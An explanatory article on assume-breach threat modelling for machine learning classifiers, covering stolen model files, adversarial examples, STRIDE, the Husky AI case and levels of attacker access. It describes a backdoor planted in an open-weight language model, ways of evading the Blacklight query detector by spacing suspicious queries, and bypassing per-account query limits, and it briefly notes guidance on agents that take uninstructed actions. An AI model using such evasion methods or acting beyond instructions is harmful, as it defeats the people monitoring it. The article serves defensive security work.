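# Assume-breach threat modelling for machine learning systems: planning for an attacker who has the model file

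## What a deployed classifier is, and what it means to assume a breach

Assume breach is the computer security principle of designing and testing a system as though an attacker already controlled some account, machine or service inside it. Microsoft's security staff have worked by it since 2009, and government agencies later made it part of an approach called zero trust. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies extended it to deployments of artificial intelligence. For a machine learning classifier in daily use, assuming a breach means working out what an attacker can do after copying or altering its stored parameters, and what the owner can still do about it.

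### The classifier, its file and its service

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an e-mail or a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes a score, a number that rises with the evidence for a label, and compares it with a threshold. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the score depends on the input. A training procedure adjusts them until the program's labels for a set of examples match, as closely as possible, the correct labels that the developers already know.

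A very small classifier can stand in for a large one. It takes three numbers, a, b and c, and computes the score

s = 3a − 2b + c − 1

and from the score a probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

The classifier returns "yes" when the score s is above 0, which is the same as the probability p being above one half, and "no" otherwise. For a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the score is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.1, the probability is about 0.475 and the label is "no". The parameters are the weights 3, −2 and 1 and the constant −1. The architecture is the form of the calculation, which is to multiply each input by a weight, add the results and a constant, and compare the total with zero.

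Anyone who has the architecture and the four parameters has the whole classifier. The model file stores the parameters and usually the architecture, and a person with suitable hardware can run the model from it. A modern image classifier has millions of parameters instead of four, but its file holds the same sort of content. Copying the file is much easier than making it, which requires computing power, training data and engineering.

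A deployed classifier is a model file plus a service. The service is the software that loads the file into memory, accepts users' inputs (called queries), runs the calculation and returns a label, sometimes with a score or probability. The service also includes the owner's identity checks, query limits and query logs, so someone who copies only the model file gets none of these controls. For large models, Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect, modify and run, from closed-weight models, which stay with their makers and usually reach customers through an online service. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in the joint paper that the article covers, warn that a provider cannot enforce its own safeguards everywhere once other people hold the weights. A thief who copies a closed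 model's file gains much the same freedom as someone who downloads an open one, though the owner never planned for it.

### Gradients, and three terms for attacks

The gradient of the score lists how fast the score changes as each input changes while the others stay fixed. For the small classifier it is (3, −2, 1), so raising a by 0.01 raises s by 0.03, and raising b by 0.01 lowers s by 0.02. The gradient of the probability is the same list multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.25 at the input above, so an extra 0.01 of a adds roughly 0.0075 to p. The label has no useful gradient, since it stays at "no" until s crosses zero and then jumps. The score's gradient is the same for every input in this classifier, but in a neural network it varies with the input, and computing it exactly requires the parameters.

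An attacker wants the gradient because it gives the direction in which a small change to the inputs raises the score the most. Moving each of the three inputs by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score, to a = 0.52, b = 0.38 and c = 0.22, brings s to 0.02 and flips the label to "yes". If "no" was the right answer, the new input is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong label.

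Transferability is the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to succeed against another. For instance, a second classifier with the score 3.1a − 1.9b + 0.9c − 1 also returns "no" for the original input and "yes" for the altered one, although the attacker never looked at this second model.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Someone able to rewrite the small classifier's file could add a rule that returns "yes" whenever c is exactly 0.777, without changing any other answer. Help Net Security describes a recent demonstration in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in an open-weight language model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared, the model disclosed a software project's credentials.

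### Threat models

A threat model is a written statement of what the owner is protecting, from whom, what the attacker can access, and what counts as harm. For the small classifier, the owner might be protecting the correctness of the label "yes" from an applicant who profits from a "yes", can send inputs and can see labels. Harm would be a "yes" that should have been a "no".

Suppose the reviewer changes one line of the threat model so that the attacker can also read the model file. The applicant can now compute the gradient on their own computer, prepare the altered input there and submit it once. The service logs a single ordinary query, so any defence that relies on detecting a run of suspicious attempts fails. Assuming a breach means also writing this version of the threat model, even when the file is well protected.

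### From preventing breaches to assuming them

Microsoft dates the strategy to 2009 in a post about the teams that carry it out. In its documentation for cloud customers, the company says it made the change because its staff saw many organisations suffering breaches despite every attempt at prevention, not because its own enterprise or cloud services had been breached. The same page defines assume breach as a mindset that guides investment, design and daily operations, and that treats applications, services, identities and networks, including internal ones, as already compromised. It lists threat modelling, code review and security testing as ways to prevent breaches. Assume-breach threat modelling applies the first of these methods to an attacker who is already inside.

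John Walton, then principal security manager for Office 365, told a Sydney conference that his group had spent most of its budget on prevention before he saw the need to rethink how it handled incidents, as iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers* reports. He began with a tabletop exercise, in which staff from across the business talked through possible attacks. He then set up two opposing teams. The red team attacks the company's own systems and records how long it takes to get in. The blue team detects the intrusion and responds, and is measured by its average times to detection and recovery. Nobody tells the blue team whether an alarm comes from the red team or a real intruder, so it has to treat each one as real. If it notices nothing within a set period, the red team deliberately triggers a response. Walton counted a recovery time of months or years as a failure and wanted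 hours, or days at most.

The red team attacks live production systems without warning the engineers who run them, though Microsoft excludes customers' data and applications as deliberate targets. Afterwards the two teams compare the red team's actions with what the other team found, and list the gaps to fix. Microsoft later added a green team to fix systemic problems. The public account of the practice dates from 11 November 2014, when Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) announced a white paper on it. Neither Walton's talk, as iTnews reported it, nor the documentation gives before-and-after figures for detection or recovery times, so the claim that the exercises shorten them relies on statements by the people who run them.

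Assuming a breach does not replace prevention. Microsoft still requires multifactor authentication, prompt patching and limited administrator rights, and it states in its documentation that preventing breaches is a critical part of any organisation's operations.

### Zero trust

Zero trust has a separate origin. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to a US defence project called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its place on the network. John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester. According to the NIST publication, the problem with a defended perimeter is that an attacker who gets through it can then move from machine to machine unhindered.

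Traditional network security works like an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource and shrinks the trusted area behind it. For each request, the system evaluates the user's identity, the device's condition and other circumstances, and grants only the access needed for the task. A request is not trusted more because it comes from the office network.

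The two lines of thought had merged by 2021, when NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* described zero trust as an "assumed breach" model and listed assume breach among its three guiding principles. Microsoft's cloud adoption guidance has a similar list, in which assuming a breach means limiting the "blast radius", or how much damage one compromised part can cause.

Two of the NSA's examples apply directly to a model file. In the first, an intruder has stolen an employee's password but is using an unfamiliar device. The password is often enough on a traditional network, but a zero-trust system refuses the device and logs the attempt. In the second, the intruder controls the employee's own device. Some compromise then occurs under any design, but a zero-trust system limits the intruder to what the employee's role allows. If that role includes reading the model file, the intruder can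 copy it. The NSA also warns that refusing access by default and always assuming an intruder is tiring for administrators, and that the benefit shrinks if they relax.

### A premise, and no estimate

To assume a breach is to adopt a premise for design, and a person can do so while thinking a breach unlikely. Microsoft (2019) says that it assumes adversaries will get in despite its confidence in its defences, and Rose and colleagues ask that machines on a company's network behave "as if an attacker is present". The NSA's 2021 wording, that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred", is less careful, and a reader could fairly take it as a statement about probability.

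A line of arithmetic separates the two ideas:

expected loss = probability of a breach × loss if a breach happens.

Prevention mainly reduces the chance of a breach. An assume-breach analysis supposes that the breach has happened and looks for ways to reduce the damage. For example, if the chance of losing the model file in a given year were 2 per cent and the loss would cost $1 million, the expected loss would be $20,000 a year, and halving either the chance or the damage would halve it. Assuming a breach doesn't show which is cheaper to halve, so an owner setting a budget still needs to estimate the chance of a breach.

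A year of clean logs therefore does not refute the assumption of a breach, and making that assumption is no reason to tell customers their data has leaked. Clean logs are also weaker evidence than they seem because, as Shinder points out in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, a breach may already have happened without the defenders' knowledge.

A usable threat model must also limit what the attacker is assumed to control, because no design can defend against someone who controls every machine and every account. The designer therefore specifies a particular foothold, such as one engineer's account with permission to read the model store, and works out what an attacker could do with it.

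### Official guidance on AI deployments

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) extended the premise to machine learning. The NSA wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that take AI systems developed by others and run them on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in high-threat, high-value settings. It does not cover organisations that only use a system deployed by others. The agencies use "AI systems" to mean systems based on machine learning, so the guidance applies to an ordinary classifier.

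The agencies state the premise in their advice on networks, where they advise deployers to adopt a zero-trust mindset, "which assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred", and to build the means to identify and contain compromises quickly. They single out the model weights as a particularly critical component and recommend two-person control over access to them, among other measures. They also tell deployers to require a threat model from the system's primary developer and to use it to plan their defences.

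The guidance contains little advice on what to do after a theft. It recommends being ready to roll back to the last known good version of a model, which deals with a faulty update or an altered file. Rolling back doesn't help when the file has been copied, because the thief already has the last good version.

Later official documents mostly address other problems. According to Claw Times, CISA and its partners issued guidance in 2025 for operators of critical infrastructure who use AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (January 2026) restates assume breach for corporate computing in general, in nearly the same words used in 2021.

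On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) and its counterparts in the same five countries released guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, they advise organisations to assume that such systems may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This is the same kind of premise, but the suspect is the AI system itself. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, goes further. Its ten voluntary practices concern agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, and its definition of such an incident excludes actions directed by an adversary. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order directed US agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST,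 NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

In December, CISA issued further guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks and called for faster containment, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). The April 2024 guidance is still the closest fit among these documents for the owner of a deployed classifier who worries about an intruder with the model file.

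## Listing every copy of the model and the threats to each

A threat model needs a list of what it covers, and for a deployed classifier that list includes more than the file the service loads. The reviewer diagrams how data moves through the system, marks where trust changes, lists the assets, assigns threats to each one and records a decision on every threat. If a copy of the model is missing from the list, nobody considers the threats to it.

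### Drawing the system

Most reviewers use a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. A process is software that works on data, a data store holds data, an external entity is a person or an outside service, and a data flow is data moving between any of these. A trust boundary is a line separating parts under different control. For the small classifier described earlier, the applicant is an external entity, the web service is a process, and the disk with the model file is a data store. The query, the label and the loading of the file are data flows, and a trust boundary runs between the applicant and the service.

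*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) includes a much larger diagram of a healthcare system that collects blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen readings from patients' sensors and returns predictions to medical staff. The diagram has two external entities, ten processes, two data stores, 25 data flows and six trust boundaries. One of the data stores is the model registry, which keeps the organisation's models with their versions and settings. Some earlier studies had drawn the model as an external entity. The method assigns only impersonation and denial of one's actions to external entities, so a reviewer who drew the model that way would never consider its theft or alteration.

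The same method examines only elements that exchange data across a trust boundary and treats everything else as safe. Jaal and Bahsi therefore left out the flow that carries the trained model from the training process to the tuning process, reasoning that the organisation's procedures can protect it. This conflicts with assuming a breach, because an intruder using a training engineer's account is already inside the boundary. A reviewer can fix this by redrawing the diagram with a new boundary around the machine assumed to be compromised. Every flow between that machine and the rest of the system then crosses a boundary, so the omitted flow is analysed too.

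### Where copies accumulate

A training run saves the finished model, often along with intermediate versions that work nearly as well. An engineer loads the model into a notebook, a document in which code runs piece by piece, and leaves a copy in the notebook's folder. A colleague adds the file to a code repository, where it stays in the history even after someone deletes it from the current version. The model registry keeps the latest release and usually the older ones too. The serving machine has one copy on disk and another in memory. Backups duplicate many of these copies and may keep them for years. If the company also ships the model inside an app, each customer's device holds a copy that the company cannot reliably take back.

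IBM's *Becoming the trainer* lists notebook environments, cloud computing, model storage and model registries among the critical components of a training environment. According to a post on stealing models in Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, a red team would look for the file in code repositories, engineers' machines and production systems. One of the four experts who reviewed the healthcare diagram suggested splitting the registry to separate the deployed model from older ones. Few people need the older versions, so the owner could restrict access to them more tightly. They still need protection because an old version may be similar enough to the current one that adversarial examples made against it also work on the current one.

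Each copy should have its own line in the inventory, giving its location, its version, who can read it, who can change it and whether anyone logs access. A thief needs only one copy, so the total risk grows with the number of lines. Suppose there are seven copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of theft in a year. The chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 0.068,

or nearly 7 per cent. Real copies are seldom independent, because one administrator's account may open several of them, and the inventory will show that overlap if it lists the accounts. It also shows which copies nobody needs, and deleting those costs very little.

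### Assigning threats with STRIDE

STRIDE is a list of six types of threat, named after their initials. Microsoft developed it in 1999, according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*. Each type of threat violates a particular security property.

| Threat | Property it breaks | Example for a model file |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An intruder downloads the file with an engineer's stolen account |
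| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder replaces the file that the service loads |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Whoever replaced the file denies it, and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An intruder copies the file |
| Denial of service | Availability | An intruder deletes the file, so the service cannot start |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user gains administrator rights on the serving machine |

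The threat types that apply depend on the element of the diagram. Jaal and Bahsi give the usual assignment, in which a process is open to all six types, a data flow to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and a data store to those three plus repudiation. Seven stored copies of a model therefore produce 28 entries before the reviewer considers the service. Many will be near-duplicates, which the reviewer can dismiss quickly.

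### Husky AI

In 2020, Johann Rehberger, a security specialist who writes the blog Embrace The Red, built an image classifier called Husky AI and published his threat model of it. Husky AI predicts whether an uploaded picture contains a husky, and it runs on a web server written in Python. In his post *The machine learning pipeline and attacks*, Rehberger called it a "playground application" for learning about machine learning and attacking it.

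In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, Rehberger lists six main assets. They are the training and validation images, the public interface, the stored model, the notebook, the key to Bing image search, and the remote login to the servers and its keys. He drew the system in Microsoft's standalone threat modelling tool, which generated 96 threats. He writes that engineers often complain that the tool produces too much noise, but he values it for raising issues that a person might overlook. He chose nine threats to test himself. Three involve sending images to the classifier until it makes a mistake. Another three concern the model file, which an intruder might read, alter, or alter and then deny altering. The rest are a compromised software library, altered training images and a notebook containing malicious code.

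He had trouble classifying the query attacks. In the body of the post he settled on spoofing, because the attacker tricks the algorithm, but the appendix lists the same attacks under tampering. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own reviewers, compares targeted misclassification to elevation of privilege, since the attacker now controls the model, and random misclassification to a temporary denial of service. For copying a model through queries, it suggests both tampering and information disclosure, with a question mark.

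STRIDE fits these attacks badly because it describes things an attacker is not allowed to do. Someone who submits an adversarial example may be using their own account and their own picture. They change nothing stored in the system, and only the label is wrong. Reviewers use STRIDE's categories as prompts, and a category that fits poorly may not bring the attack to mind. Adam Shostack, who wrote *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* (2014), explains in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) that he would not expect a STRIDE analysis to find such attacks unless the analysts had special training. A reviewer is safer using STRIDE for the copies of the file and a separate list of machine learning attacks for the service.

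### Testing three of the ratings

Rehberger rated reading the model file as low risk and accepted it. He described the protection against altering the file as weak, and recorded no protection against someone denying that they had altered it. These entries are hard to compare because "low risk" is a judgement about how much a theft would matter, while the other two describe the defences. A record with separate columns for harm, likelihood, existing controls and decision would avoid the problem.

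His reasons for accepting the theft of the file were good with respect to confidentiality. The training images were public, and he writes in Embrace The Red that only an upload limit on the code-sharing site GitHub had kept him from publishing the weights. But the same entry mentions that the file would enable further attacks, such as creating fake husky images. On 10 October 2020, after working on adversarial examples, he noted in Embrace The Red that an adversary with access to the model can produce them very efficiently.

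By accepting the theft of the file, Rehberger also gave up most of the value of the control he had proposed against evasion in a different line of the threat model. For attacks through queries, he had recorded no protection and suggested rate limiting, which caps how many images a user can submit in a given time. A cap slows someone who needs thousands of attempts, but it does nothing against an attacker who has the file and, like the applicant described earlier, submits only one prepared input.

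There is some evidence that keeping the file secret would have helped. Rehberger made pictures that fooled well-known public image models, but they did not fool Husky AI. This suggests that the public models were a poor substitute for the file itself. These were one person's early attempts, and he said he needed to test more, so they don't show that such transfers would keep failing.

Accepting the risk still seems right for Husky AI, since nobody is harmed when the program mistakes another picture for a husky. The entry should record that the risk is accepted because evasion does little harm. If someone reused the design in a spam filter, the file would be just as easy to steal, but the rating would have to rise.

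The rating for altering the file looks too generous. Rehberger's entry lists only measures to consider, such as signing the file and storing its hash (a short fingerprint that changes when the file does), and no control that was already working. Altering the file was also practical enough that he later explored two ways to plant a backdoor, described in Embrace The Red.

Rehberger warns that people often forget repudiation. It matters for recovery because an owner needs to know when the file changed to tell which backup is clean. On 10 November 2020 he described a remedy in Embrace The Red. Auditing software on the server records the time and the account whenever someone reads or writes the model file, and the server promptly sends these records to another machine, where an intruder on the server can't delete them. The same log gives evidence of theft, a risk he had accepted with no way to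 detect it. However, the log identifies only an account, which the intruder may have stolen, and it covers only the copy on that server.

The last limit points to a gap in the asset list. Husky AI lists the stored model as a single asset, but the entry for reading it refers to the copy in the experimentation environment, while the later audit covers the copy on the production server. Listing each copy separately would have made it clear that the audit left a copy unwatched.

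### Recording how one threat changes another

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, distinguish atomic threats from composite ones, which an attacker can carry out only when other conditions hold, and draw those conditions as a tree. Their case study is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar farms. An attacker could corrupt its training data by adding false readings or by changing the labels on real ones. Devices at the power stations sign the readings, so the analyst can delete the branch for false readings. The branch for changed labels stays, because the labels are added later on another platform, where the signature does not protect them.

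A simpler record is enough for many systems, with one column for what each threat requires and another for what it makes easier. The table below rewrites four of Husky AI's entries in that form, with decisions based on the discussion above. The fifth, entry D, is new because Rehberger had no separate entry for evasion by an attacker who has the model file.

| Entry | Threat | Requires | Makes easier | Decision |
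|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading the model file | Access to any copy | D | Accept only while the harm from D is acceptable |
| B | Altering the model file | Write access to the production copy | E | Sign the file and check it before loading |
| C | Evasion through queries alone | Permission to upload images | None listed | Limit the rate of queries |
| D | Evasion with the file in hand | A, and permission to upload one image | None listed | Rate again, without credit for the query limit |
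| E | Denying the alteration | B, and no trustworthy log | None listed | Send access records to another machine |

Whenever a decision or a control changes, the reviewer follows the letters to the linked entries and rates them again. Mauri and Damiani suggest a related rule that a threat should be rated at least as severe as any failure it could cause. Under this rule, the harm recorded for A should be no lower than that for D.

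The effect can also be put into numbers. If R is the event that the attacker reads the file and E is successful evasion, then

P(E) = P(R) × P(E given R) + (1 − P(R)) × P(E given no R).

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting the model file, and a 60 per cent chance of evading the classifier with it but only 5 per cent without it. These figures are invented for illustration. The overall chance of evasion is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105, about twice the 5 per cent a reviewer who considered only queries would record. Assuming a breach means setting the chance of getting the file to 100 per cent, which raises the chance of evasion to 60 per cent. The 10.5 per cent figure is useful for setting a budget, and the 60 per cent figure measures how well the remaining defences would work once the attacker has the file.

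An ordinary intrusion can also enable an attack on the model. Jaal and Bahsi give the example of an intruder who listens to the traffic between the healthcare system and the registry, collects queries and predictions, trains an imitation of the model and uses it to prepare evasive inputs. The eavesdropping would appear in most threat models as a breach of patient privacy, with no mention of evasion. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, warns in *Input threats* that many input attacks become "dramatically easier" once the attacker can access the model's attributes. It lists leaks during development separately from leaks at runtime, which fits an inventory with a line for each copy.

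### What three methods do with a stolen file

Marshall and colleagues offer a long set of review questions and a catalogue of 11 threats, most with a severity rating and countermeasures. They tell reviewers to assume that the training data and its provider are already compromised, but they don't extend this assume-breach premise to the model file. They ask what would happen if someone copied or stole the model, but their catalogue defines model stealing as rebuilding the model through legitimate queries. Copying the file would come under ordinary software security, which they consider essential because the software beneath a model is still easier to attack than the model.

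The severity ratings from Marshall and colleagues have the same weakness as Husky AI's. They rate model stealing "important" for security-sensitive models and "moderate" for others, and targeted misclassification "critical". Yet they also explain that someone with an extracted copy can develop new attacks on the deployed model entirely offline. If theft makes a critical attack much easier, its lower rating needs a justification, and they don't give one.

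Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI method starts from the assets. For each one, the analyst works out how it could fail, which security property the failure would break, and which STRIDE threat corresponds to that property. The result depends heavily on how the analyst labels the asset. The method's tables list all six threats for a deployed model but only tampering and denial of service for a trained model, even though the two files may contain identical parameters and be equally useful to a thief. Model parameters have their own row, which includes disclosure, but the attack given there is again extraction through queries. An analyst who looks up only "trained model" for the copy in training storage will miss the threat of theft.

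Mauri and Damiani also score threats with DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10 and takes the average. Tampering with the solar farm's trained model scores 6, 4, 5, 5 and 6, which averages 5.2, a medium risk. They caution that such scores are subjective and use them only for a quick first assessment. The average also doesn't account for dependencies between threats, so a threat that enables a much worse one can still get a modest score.

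Jaal and Bahsi deal with the stolen file most directly. The registry is a data store in their diagram, so disclosure and tampering both apply to it. They name theft of the model through faulty authorisation as a threat. They found 18 threats to the machine learning part of the system, and classed eight as adversarial attacks on machine learning and ten as conventional. They did not rank the threats or propose countermeasures, and they checked the results by surveying four experts from their own professional networks. One expert wanted each threat to include its impact, and another pointed out that insiders were missing.

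Their way of drawing the registry is the best starting point for a review that assumes a breach. Microsoft's questions are useful for the service and the training data, and the condition trees from STRIDE-AI show the dependencies that the other two methods describe only in prose.

### Shostack's objection

Lists of machine learning attacks often leave out the access that an attack requires. Shostack raised this objection in January 2020 about *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a companion to Microsoft's guidance. In one of its examples, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that the classifier reports a normal scan as abnormal, and the attack is listed as needing no special privileges. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack sketched how such a system might work and argued that an attacker who altered a copy of the image couldn't put it back without permission to write to the hospital's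 image store. He also considers the alteration an ordinary case of tampering. A diagram showing the attacker's position in the system would have made both points clear.

He is right that the attack on the hospital requires an intrusion, but a spammer writes the e-mail that the filter will classify and needs no access to anything inside the system. Whether the technique requires an intrusion therefore depends on who supplies the input. The hospital's entry should list write access to the image store as a requirement, and the spam filter's entry should list only the ability to send an e-mail.

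Shostack also complained that so many of Microsoft's questions are phrased for a review that readers might think threat modelling happens just before launch, led by a security adviser. He would rather ask a team early on how it will know if someone has tampered with its data. Copies of the model are also better considered early, because it is easier to decide where the file may be stored before training starts than to track down every copy afterwards.

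## Stating what the attacker can reach: levels of access to a model

Rating an attack requires knowing what access it needs, as the hospital X-ray example showed. Researchers usually sort access into three classes. A black-box attacker can only send queries, a white-box attacker has the architecture and the parameters, and "grey-box" covers everything in between. These classes are too coarse for an owner who assumes a breach, because they group a thief who holds one old backup with an intruder who reads every new release, and the owner has to respond to each differently.

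### Eight levels of access

The table below lists published categories of access roughly in order of the power they give an attacker. They come mainly from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025); *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attackers' methods that the US research organisation MITRE still updates; and *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021). The NIST and Bitton lists do not distinguish between a single copied file and continuing read access, but the difference matters for recovery.

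| Level | What the attacker sees | What the owner can log | What typically grants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the product only | The product's behaviour, such as whether a post stays up | Ordinary activity on the account | Being a customer |
| Label queries | A label for each input | Each query and the account behind it | An interface that returns decisions |
| Score queries | A label and a score for each input | Each query and the account behind it | An interface that returns scores, or a service that leaks them |
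| Partial access | Some facts about the model, such as its architecture | Very little | Research papers, technical blogs, or the owner's use of a public model |
| One copied file | The architecture and parameters of one version | The copying, if anyone logs reads of that copy, and nothing the thief does offline | A stolen backup, a misconfigured server, or an app that contains the model |
| Continuing read access | Every new version | Repeated reads, and the account behind them | An unnoticed foothold with permission to read the model registry |
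| Write access | The effect of the attacker's own changes, and often the file | Changes to the file, and a hash that no longer matches | An account that can publish models, or a dishonest supplier |
| Control of training | Some of the training data, labels or code | Changes to data and code, and each training run | A foothold in the training system, or training data from public sources |

A row does not always include the access in the rows above it. Someone who plants false examples in public training data may never see the model file, and an account with permission to upload a new model may lack permission to download the current one. An attacker can also need several levels of access at once. A thief who uses a copied file to prepare an adversarial example still has to submit it, so Bitton and colleagues list query access as a requirement even for attacks that compute exact gradients.

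The owner may also have given attackers more access than they intended. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened to Proofpoint, an e-mail security company. Senders should have been able to see only whether a message got past its spam filter and arrived. But Proofpoint attached the model's outputs to the message headers, which gave senders the equivalent of score queries. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected enough of these outputs to train an imitation of the model and prepare messages that evaded the real one. A reviewer should therefore check what the service actually returns, including headers and error messages, before filling in the access line.

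### The oracle and the parameters

The difference between query access and read access has a short formal version. Let θ be the parameters, f(x) the classifier's answer to an input x, A the attack procedure, and "aux" anything else the attacker has, such as example data.

Query access: A(aux), with permission to call an oracle O, where O(x) = f(x)

Read access: A(θ, aux)

Under query access, the attacker can use the model only as an oracle, sending it inputs and learning about its parameters, θ, from the answers. Under read access, the attacker has θ itself and can use it as an input to the attack. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) use these definitions in *SoK* for attacks that infer something about the training data, and the definitions work equally well for evasion attacks.

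The small classifier from earlier, with the score 3a − 2b + c − 1, shows how much an attacker learns at each level of access. Suppose the attacker submits a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, then raises a to 0.51. An oracle that returns labels gives "no" both times, so the attacker learns almost nothing about which direction to move in. An oracle that returns probabilities gives 0.475 and then about 0.4825, so the attacker learns that raising a helps and roughly how much. An attacker with read access has the numbers 3, −2, 1 and −1 and can find the best direction without any queries.

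Anyone who holds θ can run the classifier and so answer their own queries. Every attack that works with query access therefore also works with read access, provided that the oracle returns only what the file computes. In practice a service often does more, such as cleaning up the input, applying a list of banned words or rounding the scores. The file then reproduces only part of the service, and the attacker has to guess the rest.

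Salem and colleagues also write down an oracle with a query limit. It keeps a counter q, which starts at zero, and a limit N:

add 1 to q; if q ≤ N, return the label of x; otherwise return nothing.

A limit of N answers protects the service only if it applies to the attacker's total across all accounts. If each account has its own counter, an attacker with k accounts gets kN answers.

### What to record besides access

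Two attackers with the same level of access can differ in what they know about the defence, what data they have, how many queries they can make and how long their access lasts. The threat model should state each of these separately.

Knowing the defence can matter as much as having the model. Eykholt and colleagues tested this with an image classifier, trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool, and a detector called Blacklight, which raises an alert when a new query closely resembles one of the last 50. An attack that followed the gradient succeeded in all 100 trials without a detector, but in only 7 with Blacklight. The researchers then let the attack send harmless images between its suspicious ones. With 35 in each gap, it succeeded in 25 of 100 trials, and they report that it nearly always succeeded with longer gaps. An attacker who knows how far back the detector looks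 can choose the right gap immediately. Otherwise, the attacker has to guess, and risks being detected if the gap is too short or sending unnecessary queries if it is too long.

That experiment sent every trial input through the monitored service, even for the attack that used gradients. An attacker with a copy of the model file would run the trials on their own hardware, and Blacklight would receive a single image, with no similar images before it. The results are therefore good evidence that monitoring works against attackers who can only query the model, but very weak evidence that it works against someone who has stolen the file.

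Auxiliary data is information from outside the system, such as a collection of e-mails similar to the ones on which the owner trained a spam filter. Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning to compare how hard different kinds of access are to obtain, and the experts considered auxiliary data easy to get. A reviewer can assume that the attacker has it unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Access to the owner's training data is much rarer and belongs on a separate line.

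The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can submit before running out of money, time or accounts. NIST reports that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A limit of 10,000 queries per account therefore does little to prevent evasion, although it may control computing costs.

How long an attacker keeps access determines whether the stolen information stays current. In Bitton and colleagues' demonstration network, the training server releases a new model every hour. A thief who copied the file once would have an old version within the hour, though adversarial examples made on it might still transfer to the next one. An intruder who kept read access would always have the current version. MITRE's Persistence category covers methods of keeping access through restarts and password changes. An entry that assumes continuing access should mention which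 of these methods the owner has tried to prevent.

### How three published schemes divide access

NIST separates what an attacker can do from what an attacker knows. Its list of capabilities for attacks on classifiers and similar systems has six items:

- control of some training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs at the time of use
- control of the source code
- query access
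- "label limit", which means that the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples they add

The list does not include reading the model file, which appears only as a kind of knowledge. NIST also leaves conventional attacks on the computers that host a model to other security taxonomies. A reviewer who used only these six items would therefore consider an attacker who reconstructs the model through queries, but could easily overlook one who copies the file from a server.

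The terms for an attacker's knowledge can also cause confusion. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data, and calls an attacker who has the parameters but not the data grey-box. Salem and colleagues would call that second attacker white-box too, because their definition requires only direct access to the model. A threat model can avoid this problem by listing what the attacker has, for example "architecture and parameters of the March release, no training data".

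Release 2026.07 of MITRE's ATLAS divides attacks into 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker pursues at different stages, such as getting in, moving between machines or stealing data. The AI Model Access tactic covers levels of access from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the physical place where a sensor collects its data. MITRE notes that an attacker may use different levels at different points in the same attack. The access may come through the machine that hosts the model, a public interface or a product that contains the model.

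Copying a file also involves the tactics Collection and Exfiltration. Collection means gathering material before a theft, and MITRE names code repositories, model repositories and large file stores as common sources. Exfiltration means getting the material out. Dividing an intrusion into tactics helps a reviewer describe how it unfolds and where someone might notice it. The tactics work less well for stating what access an attacker has, because an entry that cites only "AI Model Access" could refer to a customer or to a thief with the complete file.

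Bitton and colleagues come closest to what an assume-breach review needs. They list 11 kinds of access, keep a separate list for knowledge, and record whether access to a component allows reading or writing. The access list has separate entries for label queries, score queries, and seeing the model's predictions without being able to choose the inputs. The terms black-box and white-box do not cover the last of these.

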